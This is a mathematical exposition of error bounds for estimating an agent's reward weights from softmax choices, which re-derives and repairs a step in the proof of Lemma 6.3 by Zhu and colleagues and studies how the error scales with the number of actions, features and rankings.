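Without noise in the sample, the score would be zero, and so would the error, at least in the norm of $\Sigma$. Noise gives $\ell$ a slight slope at the true parameters, so moving downhill from them improves the fit. This improvement grows in proportion to the distance moved, but the curvature term that offsets it grows with the square of the distance, so the minimum can't be far from the true parameters.

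Zhu and colleagues have $\kappa$ in this inequality where Taylor's theorem gives $\kappa/2$. The slip does no harm, since an unspecified $C$ can absorb a factor of 2, and a slightly different argument avoids the factor altogether. Because $\hat\theta$ is a minimum over a convex set that contains $\theta^*$, $\ell$ cannot start to fall as we move from $\hat\theta$ towards $\theta^*$, so $\nabla\ell(\hat\theta)^\top\Delta\le0$. Between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$ the slope along $\Delta$ rises by at least $\kappa\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$. It starts at $g^\top\Delta$ and ends at or below zero, so

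$$\kappa\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2\;\le\;-g^\top\Delta$$

The next step separates the noise from the error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $-g^\top\Delta$ is at most $\|g\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}$, so the score $g$ has to be measured using the inverse of the matrix used for the error $\Delta$. The inverse sensibly gives more weight to noise along directions in which the observed states contain little contrast, because $\Sigma$ is small there.

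When $\lambda=0$, dividing both sides by $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ leaves

$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma\;\le\;\frac{\|g\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}}{\kappa}$$

If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, as with one-hot features, we can use the pseudoinverse instead. This works because the score is always a combination of feature differences, so it has no component in the null space of $\Sigma$.

When $\lambda$ is positive, the error norm on the right includes a ridge part that the curvature does not control. The proof adds $\kappa\lambda\|\Delta\|^2$ to both sides and uses the fact that two allowed vectors are at most $2B$ apart, so the added term is at most $4\kappa\lambda B^2$. Solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives

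$$\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}^2\;\le\;\frac{\|g\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}^2}{\kappa^2}+8\lambda B^2$$

This is where the $\lambda B^2$ in the lemma comes from.

The same argument works if the fitting algorithm stops at a point where $\ell$ is $\epsilon$ above its minimum, but the right-hand side of the inequality with $\kappa/2$ gains a term $\epsilon$, as Zhu and colleagues remark in their two-option proof. The squared error can then grow by a multiple of $\epsilon/\kappa$. With $\kappa=0.00175$, the observer would want a very small $\epsilon$, which Newton's method achieves in a few steps.

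### How large the noise can be

What remains is to show that the score is probably small. Zhu and colleagues break it into contributions from pairs of alternatives. For each observed choice $i$ and each pair of actions $a$ and $b$, define a number $V^i_{ab}$ that depends on what the agent did:

$$V^i_{ab}=\begin{cases}\pi(b|s_i)&\text{if the agent took }a\\-\pi(a|s_i)&\text{if the agent took }b\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

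The average of $V^i_{ab}$ is $\pi(a|s_i)\pi(b|s_i)-\pi(b|s_i)\pi(a|s_i)=0$. Multiplying each $V^i_{ab}$ by the feature difference $\phi(s_i,a)-\phi(s_i,b)$ and summing over the pairs gives the features of the action taken minus the average features. This is the contribution of choice $i$ to the score, apart from the sign and the factor $1/n$.

When the agent in the example takes top, the weights are 0.245 for the pair top and middle, 0.090 for top and bottom, and 0 for middle and bottom. The weighted sum of the feature differences is $(0.335,-0.245,-0.090)$, which is the one-hot vector for top minus the choice probabilities.

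Now stack all these numbers into one long vector $V$ and all the feature differences into a matrix $X$ with $d$ columns and one row for each choice and pair. The score is $g=-X^\top V/n$, and its squared length in the norm we need is

$$\|g\|^2_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}=V^\top M V,\qquad M=\frac{1}{n^2}\,X(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

An expression of the form $V^\top MV$ is called a quadratic form, and there are standard limits on how large it can get when $V$ is random. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*, prove one with explicit constants. They call a random vector $V$ with mean zero subgaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if $\mathbb E\exp(\alpha^\top V)\le\exp(\sigma^2\|\alpha\|^2/2)$ for every fixed vector $\alpha$. Roughly, $V$ is no more likely to stray far from zero in any direction than a normal vector with variance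 $\sigma^2$. For such a vector, and for any $t>0$,

$$\Pr\Big[V^\top MV>\sigma^2\big(\operatorname{tr}M+2\sqrt{t\operatorname{tr}M^2}+2t\|M\|\big)\Big]\le e^{-t}$$

where $\|M\|$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M$. If $V$ were normal with independent components of variance $\sigma^2$, its quadratic form would average $\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}M$. The other two terms allow for bad luck, and the last one dominates when $t$ is large. Hsu and colleagues obtain the same inequality for subgaussian vectors as for normal ones.

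The components of $V$ for one choice depend on each other, since the agent can take only one action. The inequality still applies because its condition is on the whole vector. For each choice, the components' absolute values add up to one minus the probability of the action taken, which is less than 1. The sum $\alpha^\top V^i$ therefore lies between $-\|\alpha\|$ and $\|\alpha\|$. It also has mean zero, so Hoeffding's lemma (the fact about bounded variables that underlies Hoeffding's inequality) gives $\sigma=1$. Different choices are independent once the states are fixed, so $\sigma=1$ also holds for the whole of $V$.

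That independence depends on how the observer collected the data. Zhu and colleagues assume that the states come from a fixed distribution, so knowing all the states reveals nothing about the actions. In one long trajectory, later states reveal information about earlier actions. For example, if a bus's mileage is back at zero next month, its engine must have been replaced this month. Fixing all the states at the start of the argument would then no longer leave the choices random.

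To apply the inequality, we need the size of $M$. Since $\Sigma$ counts each pair of actions in both orders and $X$ has one row per pair, $X^\top X=n|A|^2\Sigma/2$. The trace of $M$ is then

$$\operatorname{tr}M=\frac{|A|^2}{2n}\operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\big)\;\le\;\frac{|A|^2 d}{2n}$$

because the matrix inside the trace on the right has $d$ eigenvalues, none larger than 1. For the same reason $\|M\|\le|A|^2/2n$ and $\operatorname{tr}M^2\le|A|^4d/4n^2$. Setting $t=\log(1/\delta)$, we get, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

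$$\|g\|^2_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}\;\le\;\frac{|A|^2}{2n}\Big(d+2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}+2\log(1/\delta)\Big)\;\le\;\frac{3|A|^2}{2n}\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)$$

The last step applies $2\sqrt{ab}\le a+b$, for nonnegative $a$ and $b$, to the inequality for $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}^2$. This proves Lemma 6.3 as stated and shows that the missing constant $C$ can be $\sqrt8$ (about 2.83) in general, or $\sqrt{1.5}$ (about 1.22) when $\lambda=0$.

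### The step that fails in the published proof

The trajectory proof sets up the same quadratic form but then simplifies it too early. Zhu and colleagues observe that no eigenvalue of $M$ exceeds $|A|^2/n$ (in the notation for single actions) and replace $M$ by that number times the identity matrix. This gives

$$\|g\|^2_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}\;\le\;\frac{|A|^2}{n}\,\|V\|^2$$

which is true. They then cite the tail inequality of Hsu and colleagues for the claim that $\|V\|^2\le C(d+\log(1/\delta))$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. That cannot hold for large $n$. Every observed choice adds its own components to $V$, so $\|V\|^2$ keeps growing as data accumulate, while the claimed limit stays where it is.

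In the example, a choice of top adds 0.068 to $\|V\|^2$, a choice of middle adds 0.451 and a choice of bottom adds 0.502, for an average of 0.201 per choice. After 1,000 choices, $\|V\|^2$ is about 201. The claimed limit at $\delta=0.05$ is $C$ times 6.0, so $C$ would have to be at least about 33. After a million choices, it would have to be about 33,000. The problem occurs in every sample, since $\|V\|^2$ would be 68 even if the agent chose top all 1,000 times.

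Putting the correct size of $\|V\|^2$ into the simplified inequality does not help either. If $\|V\|^2$ is about $0.2n$, the $n$ cancels, and the bound on the squared score stays near 1.8 however many choices the observer records. The published argument, carried out correctly from that point, would therefore not show that the estimate improves with more data.

We can fix this by keeping $M$ as it is. When $\lambda=0$, $M$ equals $|A|^2/2n$ times a projection, which keeps the part of $V$ in a certain subspace and discards the rest. The subspace has at most $d$ dimensions because $X$ has $d$ columns. A positive $\lambda$ shrinks what remains a little further. In the example with 1,000 choices, $V$ has 3,000 components, but the score depends only on their total for each pair of actions, and the positive and negative terms in those totals mostly cancel. The projected part of $V$ has an average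 squared length of 0.16 for any $n$. Replacing $M$ with a multiple of the identity ignores this cancellation and counts the noise in all 3,000 dimensions.

The repair uses the same method as Zhu and colleagues' proof for choices between two options, which keeps the matrix and bounds its trace by $d/n$. The argument above only adds a factor for the number of actions. Their two proofs for rankings of several options also replace the matrix by a multiple of the identity. Lemma 6.3 is therefore correct as stated, although the proof a reader would turn to does not establish it.

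No later version appears to correct the step. Zhu and colleagues posted five versions of the preprint between January 2023 and February 2024, and the fifth, the latest as of April 2025, still contains it. The 2023 conference version predates the fifth preprint. The acknowledgements thank a reader for finding mistakes in the proof of a different theorem.

### What each quantity does

The curvature limit does not depend on the number of choices $n$, but the squared score shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the error bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

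The dimension $d$ enters the bound through the trace of $M$. Noise can shift the estimate in $d$ directions, and each direction adds about the same amount to the bound on the squared score. With a separate feature for each state and action, the amount of data the observer needs therefore grows in proportion to the number of states.

The bound adds $\log(1/\delta)$ to $d$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability, because of the choice of tail inequality. Hsu and colleagues compare their inequality with a more familiar one for sums of random vectors, a version of Bernstein's inequality, in which a factor that depends on $\delta$ multiplies the whole trace. With $d=100$, $\delta=0.05$ and noise of variance 1 in each direction, the squared length of the noise averages 100. The inequality of Hsu and colleagues bounds the squared length at about 141, while the leading terms of the Bernstein version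 give about 3,480.

The curvature constant $\kappa$ is in the denominator of the error bound and shrinks exponentially in $LB$, the largest choice value that the limits on features and weights allow. Adding 1 to $LB$ multiplies the error bound by $e^4$, about 55, and the number of choices needed for a given accuracy by $e^8$, about 3,000. For the agent with the same underlying values and a temperature of 0.1, whose weights have length 14.1, the bound after 1,000 choices is around $10^{24}$.

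The bound is proportional to the number of actions $|A|$. In the curvature step, the factor $1/|A|^2$ appears in both $F$ and $\Sigma$ and cancels. The dependence on $|A|$ comes from the noise step, where the proof treats each pair of actions as a separate source of noise. A more careful treatment of the score removes this dependence.

The table shows what happens to the bound in the three-action example when one quantity changes and the rest stay fixed, with $C=1$, $\lambda=0$ and $\delta=0.05$ to begin with. (With one-hot features, $d$ and $|A|$ would really change together.)

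| Change | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| None ($n=1{,}000$) | 133 |
| 4,000 choices | 66 |
| $\delta=0.0005$ | 177 |
| $d=30$ | 312 |
| 6 actions | 266 |
| $LB$ larger by 1 | 7,261 |

The ridge $\lambda$ can be zero in this example, and a positive value would not make the bound useful. For two options, Zhu and colleagues suggest the $\lambda$ that makes the two terms under the square root equal. In this example, that $\lambda$ is about 8,800, while the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is two thirds, so the ridge would dominate the norm.

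### The bound after a thousand choices

The first row of the table comes from $d=3$, $L=1$, $B=\sqrt2$ and $\delta=0.05$:

$$\frac{1}{0.00175}\sqrt{\frac{9\times(3+2.996)}{1{,}000}}\approx572\times0.232\approx133$$

After 1,000 choices, this bound adds nothing to what the limit $B$ already implies. Any two weight vectors of length at most $\sqrt2$ whose entries sum to zero are within 2.31 of each other in the norm of $\Sigma$, so an observer who ignored the data and picked any allowed vector would have an error of at most 2.31. The bound falls below 2.31 only after about 3.3 million choices, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 1.8 billion.

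Assuming $C=1$ hardly affects this. The derivation above doesn't justify a constant this small, but the sharper of its two limits on the score, which has no unspecified constant, gives 149 instead of 133.

The lemma does establish the rate. For a fixed set of actions and fixed limits on the features and weights, the error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$. This holds at every sample size, for every allowed $\theta^*$ and for whatever states the observer sees. The bound has the correct rate in $n$, because the typical error of the estimate shrinks at the same rate, but an observer cannot use the lemma to decide whether a thousand choices are enough.

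For the sample with counts of 650, 255 and 95, the actual error is 0.048, so the bound of 133 is about 2,800 times too large. Since we know the true weights in this example, we can compute the score, whose length in the relevant norm is 0.023. The noise step bounds this length by 0.232, which is ten times larger. The curvature step accounts for the remaining factor of about 280. Along the line from the truth to this estimate, the curvature averages 0.46 times $\Sigma$, while the proof uses only 0.00175 times $\Sigma$.

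## How the error depends on the number of actions

Extra actions increase the number of choices an observer needs by much less than the bound in Lemma 6.3 implies. The lemma bounds the squared error by a quantity proportional to $|A|^2$. If the error grew at that rate, an observer would need a hundred times as many choices to learn from an agent with 30 actions as from one with three, even with the same number of features and the same limits on the values. Extra actions do make the problem harder when each has its own value, but only because there are then more values to estimate.

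### How the factor disappears

The factor $|A|^2$ comes from the noise step, where the squared length of the score is $V^\top MV$ and the trace of $M$ is at most $|A|^2d/2n$. The easiest starting point is the average of this squared length with $\lambda=0$.

The noise from different choices is independent and averages zero, so products of noise from two different choices average out. Only the products within each choice's own noise, $V^i$, remain. If the squared length of $V^i$ never exceeds some number $v$, then

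$$\mathbb E\,\|g\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}\;\le\;v\operatorname{tr}M\;\le\;\frac{v\,|A|^2d}{2n}$$

Zhu and colleagues treat the noise from each choice as order 1. Setting $v=1$ gives $|A|^2d/2n$, which has the same factor as the lemma.

But the noise from one choice shrinks as the number of actions grows. When the agent takes action $a$, the nonzero entries of $V^i$ are, up to sign, the probabilities of the other actions. The squared length of $V^i$ is therefore the sum of $\pi(b|s_i)^2$ over $b\ne a$, which is at most the largest choice probability in that state. Since every choice value lies between $-LB$ and $LB$, no probability exceeds $e^{2LB}/|A|$. Using this for $v$ gives

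$$\mathbb E\,\|g\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}\;\le\;\frac{|A|\,e^{2LB}d}{2n}$$

With 100 equally likely actions, for example, $V^i$ has 99 nonzero entries of size 0.01, and its squared length is 0.0099 instead of 1.

One factor of $|A|$ is left because this argument still allows all the noise in a choice to point in the direction that $M$ stretches most. We can avoid that by computing the average directly. The score is an average of $n$ independent terms, and its covariance matrix is $F/n$, with the Fisher information $F$ taken at the true parameter. So

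$$\mathbb E\,\|g\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\frac1n\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}F\big)$$

and all we need is an upper limit on $F$ in terms of $\Sigma$.

Take any vector $x$ and any observed state $s$, and write $y_b=x^\top\phi(s,b)$. Then $x^\top Fx$ is the variance of $y$ under the agent's choice probabilities, averaged over the observed states, while $x^\top\Sigma x$ is twice the average variance under equal probabilities. A variance is never larger than the mean squared distance from some other fixed number. If $\bar y$ is the plain average of the $y_b$, the variance under the agent's probabilities is at most

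$$\sum_b\pi(b|s)\,(y_b-\bar y)^2\;\le\;\frac{e^{2LB}}{|A|}\sum_b(y_b-\bar y)^2$$

The right-hand side is $e^{2LB}$ times the variance under equal probabilities. It follows that $x^\top Fx\le\tfrac12e^{2LB}\,x^\top\Sigma x$ for every $x$, and

$$\mathbb E\,\|g\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}\;\le\;\frac{e^{2LB}d}{2n}$$

This limit does not contain $|A|$. When the values are equal, the variance of $V^i$ in any one direction is at most $1/|A|^2$, which cancels the $|A|^2$ in the trace of $M$.

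The table gives the number that multiplies $d/n$ in each limit, with $LB=\sqrt2$ as in the running example.

| Actions | Noise of order 1: $\lvert A\rvert^2/2$ | Shrinking noise: $\lvert A\rvert e^{2LB}/2$ | Direct average: $e^{2LB}/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 25.4 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 84.6 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 846 | 8.5 |

For three actions, the original limit is the smallest. The direct average gives a smaller limit than the original from five actions upwards, where $|A|$ exceeds $e^{LB}$, and the limit with a single $|A|$ is smaller than the original only from 17 upwards. All three are far above the average squared score in the running example, which is $0.73/n$. With $d=3$, the original limit is $13.5/n$, the limit with a single $|A|$ is $76/n$, and the direct average gives $25/n$.

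With one-hot features we can avoid the exponential as well. In one state, $\Sigma$ is then $2/|A|$ times a projection, and the average squared score is exactly

$$\frac{|A|}{2n}\Big(1-\sum_a\pi(a|s)^2\Big)\;\le\;\frac{|A|-1}{2n}$$

because the squared probabilities add up to at least $1/|A|$. For the running example this gives a limit of $1/n$.

With shared features, however, the exponential factor can actually occur. Suppose one feature equals 1 for a single action and $-1$ for the other 999, and its weight is 1. The agent then takes the special action with probability 0.0073 instead of 0.001, and the feature's variance is 7.3 times its value under equal probabilities. The limit of this ratio is $e^2=7.4$.

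We divide by $\kappa^2$ to get from the score to the estimate. With the published curvature constant, the average squared error in the norm of $\Sigma$ is at most $2e^{10LB}d/n$, whereas the original noise limit gives $2|A|^2e^{8LB}d/n$. The new bound replaces $|A|^2$ with another factor of $e^{2LB}$, so it is tighter when there are many actions with moderate values and looser when there are few actions with extreme values.

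Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, prove that if all values lie between $-b$ and $b$, the covariance matrix of a single softmax choice is at least $e^{-2b}$ times the one for equal probabilities. Their proof replaces every probability with the smallest possible one, whereas the argument above used the largest. Here $b$ is $LB$, so the result raises $\kappa$ from $e^{-4LB}/2$ to $e^{-2LB}/2$. The limit on the average squared error then becomes $2e^{6LB}d/n$, which still does not contain $|A|$.

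### Rarely seen states

An average can hide rare but large errors, and a high-probability bound has to allow for them. The limit with a single $|A|$ needs no change. Hoeffding's lemma applies to $V^i$ with its smaller length, so the vector $V$ is subgaussian with $\sigma^2=e^{2LB}/|A|$. The tail inequality of Hsu and colleagues then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for whatever states the observer sees,

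$$\|g\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}\;\le\;\frac{|A|\,e^{2LB}}{2n}\Big(d+2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}+2\log(1/\delta)\Big)$$

Removing the last $|A|$ comes at a price. Let $R$ be the largest possible contribution of one choice, which is the length of $\phi(s_i,a)-\bar\phi_i$ in the norm of $\Sigma^{-1}$, maximised over the observed states and all actions. Talagrand's inequality, a relative of Bernstein's that works with both the variance and the largest possible term of a sum, gives

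$$\|g\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}\;\le\;C\left(\frac{e^{2LB}\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}+\frac{R^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{n^2}\right)$$

for some numerical constant $C$. If every observed state appears at least $m$ times, $R^2$ is at most $|A|n/m$, and the second term is at most $|A|\log^2(1/\delta)/mn$. So $|A|$ can return through states that the observer has seen only a few times, though it no longer multiplies $d$.

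An example shows that this is not just another weakness of the proof. Suppose that a state appears once in the data and has 100 equally good actions, and that a feature is nonzero only for one of these actions. In the direction of this feature, the squared score averages $1/2n$. The agent takes the action with the nonzero feature with probability 1/100, and the squared score is then 99 times its average. Otherwise it is 1/99 of its average. A bound must hold in this 1 percent of cases if it may fail only 0.5 percent of the time, but not if it may fail 5 percent of the time.

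The extra term is often small compared with the main one. With 100 actions, ten features, $LB=\sqrt2$ and $\delta=0.05$, and leaving out $C$, the main term is $220/n$ and the extra term is at most $897/mn$. If every observed state appears at least ten times, the extra term is less than half the main one. The extra term can also be small without repeated states, as long as each feature varies among the available actions often enough. If each feature does so in a fixed share of the data, $R$ stays bounded as $n$ grows, and the extra term falls as $1/n^2$.

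### One value per action

The effect of extra actions on the error depends on what the observer has to estimate. In the running example, there is one state and every action has its own free value, so $d=|A|$. If the values are close together, the observer sees each action about $n/|A|$ times. The observed frequency of an action then has a relative error of about $\sqrt{|A|/n}$. The estimated value is the logarithm of the frequency up to a shared constant, so its squared error is about $|A|/n$.

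The bound on the squared error in Lemma 6.3 contains the factor $|A|^2 d$, so it is of order $|A|^3/n$. The table compares the two bounds, leaving out the curvature constant and all numerical factors.

| Actions | Times each is seen in 1,000 choices | Squared error, $\lvert A\rvert/n$ | Order of the lemma, $\lvert A\rvert^3/n$ | Choices needed for 0.01 | The same by the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
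| 3 | 333 | 0.003 | 0.027 | 300 | 2,700 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |

The rule $|A|/n$ is rough when the values differ. In the running example, the observer sees bottom only about 90 times in 1,000 choices, and the average squared error over the three values is about 0.0037, compared with 0.003 under the rule.

When all actions have equal values, the squared error in the norm of $\Sigma$ is close to $2(|A|-1)/n$ in large samples. No unbiased estimator can do better, because the Cramér-Rao bound limits their accuracy by the inverse of the Fisher information. Some dependence on the number of actions is therefore unavoidable in this case. The direct calculation gives the same dependence, since $e^{2LB}d/n$ with $d=|A|$ is proportional to $|A|/n$.

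The same holds with many states. If each of $|S|$ states has $|A|$ free values, then $d=|S||A|$ and the squared error in the norm of $\Sigma$ is of order $|S||A|/n$. The lemma's bound is larger by a factor of order $|A|^2$.

### Features shared between actions

If the observer describes every action with the same $d$ features, so that a new action brings no new parameter, extra actions add a little information. For example, a driver choosing among routes might care about time, tolls and distance whether there are three routes or thirty.

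Let the agent choose almost uniformly among $K$ actions whose feature vectors are independent draws from a distribution with covariance matrix $S$. The Fisher information from one choice is the average squared spread of the $K$ feature vectors around their own mean. That mean moves with the sample, so the spread is slightly too small on average, in the same way that a sample variance is if one divides by $K$ instead of $K-1$:

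$$\mathbb E\,F=\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)S$$

A choice between two actions thus carries half of $S$, a choice among ten carries 0.9 of it, and a choice among a hundred carries 0.99. The average squared error, measured in the norm of $S$, is about

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac dn$$

in large samples. Going from two actions to any larger number can at most halve it. With ten features and 1,000 choices, it falls from 0.020 with two actions to 0.011 with ten and 0.0101 with a hundred. The quantity $|A|^2d/n$ from the lemma rises over the same range from 0.04 to 1 and then to 100.

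The gain from adding actions is visible only when the error is measured in a norm that doesn't change with the set of actions. $\Sigma$ averages $2(1-1/K)S$, so it also grows with $K$, and the squared error in the norm of $\Sigma$ is about $2d/n$ for any number of actions.

The gain also depends on the new actions having different features from the old ones, since an exact copy adds no new feature differences to compare. The gain can exceed a factor of two when the agent's choices are far from uniform. If the agent nearly always prefers one of two actions, most of its choices provide little information about the reward, while a larger set is more likely to contain an action nearly as good as the best one.

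### Picking one option from several

Statisticians studied this kind of data well before Lemma 6.3, usually in settings where people choose or rank items. Most of that work gives each item its own value, which corresponds to one-hot features in the notation used here.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, bound the minimax risk, the smallest worst-case average error any estimator can achieve. For $n$ pairwise comparisons among $N$ items, the minimax squared error is of order $N/n$ in a norm based on which pairs were compared. The upper and lower bounds agree up to factors that depend only on the range of the values and the noise, and maximum likelihood achieves the upper bound.

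Shah and colleagues then extend the result to people who pick one item out of $K$, and again find that the error scales as $N/n$. They treat $K$ as a constant, arguing that people struggle to compare more than about seven options. Their upper and lower bounds contain further factors that depend on $K$, both directly and through the choice probabilities. For softmax choice with bounded values, the factor in the upper bound grows as $K^4$ in their norm. The square of their norm is $K^2/2$ times the square of the norm of $\Sigma$, so the upper bound becomes $K^2N/n$ in the norm of $\Sigma$, with the same $K^2$ as in Lemma 6.3. After the same conversion, the lower bound shrinks at least as fast as $1/K^2$. The gap between the bounds is therefore wide when $K$ is large, and Shah and colleagues write that understanding the best choice of $K$ would need a more refined analysis.

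(Anyone repeating this conversion should compute the softmax curvature afresh. The formula in their worked example is too small by a factor of about $K^2$ when the values are equal. Their theorem holds for fixed $K$ regardless, because it only needs the curvature to be positive.)

Zhu and colleagues also treat the number of options as a constant when people rank them. This is reasonable for a questionnaire, where the designer can limit the options to suit a human judge, but not for inverse reinforcement learning, where the options are all the actions available to the agent. The bound for whole trajectories replaces $|A|$ with the number of possible trajectories, which can be far larger.

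The covariance result of Hajek and colleagues is enough to settle how the error depends on $K$ in one natural design. Suppose each observation shows the agent $K$ items drawn at random from $N$, the agent picks one, and all values lie between $-b$ and $b$. The squared length of the summed score averages at most $n$, since each pick adds at most 1. For large $n$, the curvature of the summed log-likelihood is at least about $e^{-2b}n(1-1/K)/(N-1)$ in every direction that matters. Dividing one by the square of the other limits the average squared Euclidean error to about

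$$e^{4b}\Big(\frac{K}{K-1}\Big)^2\frac{(N-1)^2}{n}$$

When all values are equal, the Cramér-Rao bound for the same design is $\frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{(N-1)^2}{n}$. The two bounds differ by a factor of at most $2e^{4b}$, and neither grows with $K$. This is another case of shared features, because the parameters are the $N$ item values and showing more items at a time adds no parameters.

These results assume that the design mixes the items well. For pairwise comparisons, Shah and colleagues show that the squared Euclidean error is of order $N^2/n$ if every item is compared with every other equally often. If the items form a chain and each is compared only with its neighbors, the error is at least of order $N^3/n$ and may be as large as $N^4/n$. An observer faces a similar problem when different states offer different actions, because two actions that never appear together can be compared only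 through a chain of others. The norm based on the compared pairs does not reflect this difficulty, since it counts only errors in the comparisons that occurred. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) notes that the bounds of both groups are not sharp for every such design, although both show that the pattern of comparisons determines the rate.

Related results come from research on bandit problems, in which a decision-maker learns by trying options. *MNL-Bandit* (2017) studies a seller who repeatedly offers up to $K$ of $N$ products to customers, each of whom makes a softmax choice among them or buys nothing. Regret is the revenue lost compared with always offering the best set. Over $T$ customers, any policy has a worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt{NT/K}$, and the paper's algorithm comes within a factor of $\sqrt K$ of this. Chen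 and Wang later raised the lower bound to order $\sqrt{NT}$ for $K$ below $N/4$, matching the algorithm's regret. The average loss per customer is then of order $\sqrt{N/T}$, which has the same form as $\sqrt{d/n}$ and again does not depend on $K$. But a bound on regret does not bound estimation error, because a seller can stop offering a poor product without learning exactly how poor it is, while an observer who wants to recover rewards needs the values of the bad actions too.

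### Full rankings

A person who ranks all $K$ options reveals more than one who picks a favourite. In the standard model, a ranking is a series of softmax choices: the person picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With nearly equal values, the Fisher information from one ranking averages

$$\Big(K-\sum_{j=1}^K\frac1j\Big)S$$

because the choice from the last $j$ options contributes $1-1/j$. The table gives the multiple of $S$ for a single pick and for a full ranking.

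| Options | One pick | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.92 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 6.17 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 94.8 |

A ranking of many options therefore gives nearly as much information as $K$ single picks, and the squared error should fall roughly as $1/K$. Hajek and colleagues prove nearly this rate for $n$ rankings of $K$ items drawn at random from $N$. Their lower bound on the squared Euclidean error is of order $N^2/(Kn)$. This bound applies even to an estimator that sees the random scores behind each ranking, and so to any that uses only the rankings. Their upper bound for maximum likelihood is larger by a factor of $\log N$ and a constant that grows as $e^{8b}$.

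Their simulation results are consistent with this. They generated full rankings of 1,024 items and cut them into separate rankings of $K$ items, with $K$ running from 512 down to 2, which kept the total number of ranked items the same. Going from full rankings to pairs raised the squared error about fourfold when all values were equal, as the formula above predicts, and about sixfold when the values ranged from $-2$ to 2. The error also depended much less on the range of the values than their upper bound suggests, since the factor $e^{8b}$ in the bound grows about nine-million-fold between those two settings.

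For rankings described by shared features, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error with a factor of $K^4$. One factor of $K^2$ comes from counting pairs of options, like the $|A|^2$ in Lemma 6.3. The other arises because they bound the noise from a ranking by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which can be as large as $K$. They call the dependence on $K$ "likely to be loose", and it is also in the wrong direction. From $K=4$ to $K=9$, $K^4$ rises by a factor of 26, while the squared error in their norm falls by a factor of 3.2, according to the calculation for nearly equal values.

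Zhu and colleagues also analyse a cruder estimator that splits each ranking into all its pairs and treats the pairs as independent. Its bound has no factor of $K$, but they point out that the estimator has a larger variance in large samples than full maximum likelihood. They attribute the difference between the bounds to their loose analysis of full maximum likelihood. In their simulation with three normally distributed features and between 10 and 500 rankings, full maximum likelihood had the smaller error for both $K=4$ and $K=9$. Its advantage was larger for $K=9$, even though the factor $K^4$ makes its bound weaker there.

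## Getting an error estimate tight enough to use

In the running example, the published bound allows an error of 133 after 1,000 choices, while the typical error is about 0.09. Most of this gap comes from the curvature constant $\kappa$. We can remove $\kappa$ from the main term by measuring the error with the curvature at the true weights.

### Why $\kappa$ is so small

The log-likelihood curves less at weights that make some actions very rare, because the choices then carry little information about how bad those actions are. The constant $\kappa$ must hold even at the least informative weights in the allowed set. The table shows how fast $\kappa$ shrinks. For comparison, the last column gives the smallest curvature, as a multiple of $\Sigma$, at three evenly spaced values whose weight vector has length $LB$ (with $L=1$).

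| $LB$ | $\kappa=e^{-4LB}/2$ | $1/\kappa$ | Curvature at evenly spaced values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.068 | 15 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.0092 | 109 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.00017 | 5,960 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.000000056 | 17.8 million | 0.0073 |

The constant $\kappa$ is smaller than it needs to be, even for the worst allowed weights, because the proof gives every action its lowest possible probability at once. In the running example, these three probabilities add up to 0.059 instead of 1. The lowest curvature at any allowed weights is 0.168 times $\Sigma$, and 0.168 is 96 times $\kappa$. Using it in place of $\kappa$ would cut the bound from 133 to 1.4. The covariance result of Hajek and colleagues gives a constant of 0.030 and a bound of 7.9.

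Even an exact worst-case calculation would give a looser error bound if the observer chose a larger $B$ to be safe. With $B=4$, the allowed set includes weights where the curvature is only 0.007 times $\Sigma$, although neither the agent nor the data have changed.

### Measuring the error with the agent's own probabilities

We can measure the error $\Delta$ in the estimated weights by $\|\Delta\|_F$, where $F$ is the Fisher information at the true weights. The squared norm is the variance of the error in the action values under the agent's own action probabilities, averaged over the observed states. Errors in the values of actions the agent rarely takes therefore add little to the norm. Half the squared norm is approximately the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and fitted policies.

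The matching norm for the score uses the inverse of $F$. Since the covariance of the score is $F/n$,

$$\mathbb E\,\|g\|^2_{F^{-1}}=\frac1n\operatorname{tr}(F^{-1}F)=\frac dn$$

This is exact for every $n$ if the model is correct, and it doesn't involve $|A|$, $L$ or $B$. If the choices leave some directions undetermined, we use the pseudoinverse, and $d$ becomes the number of directions they determine, which is 2 in the running example.

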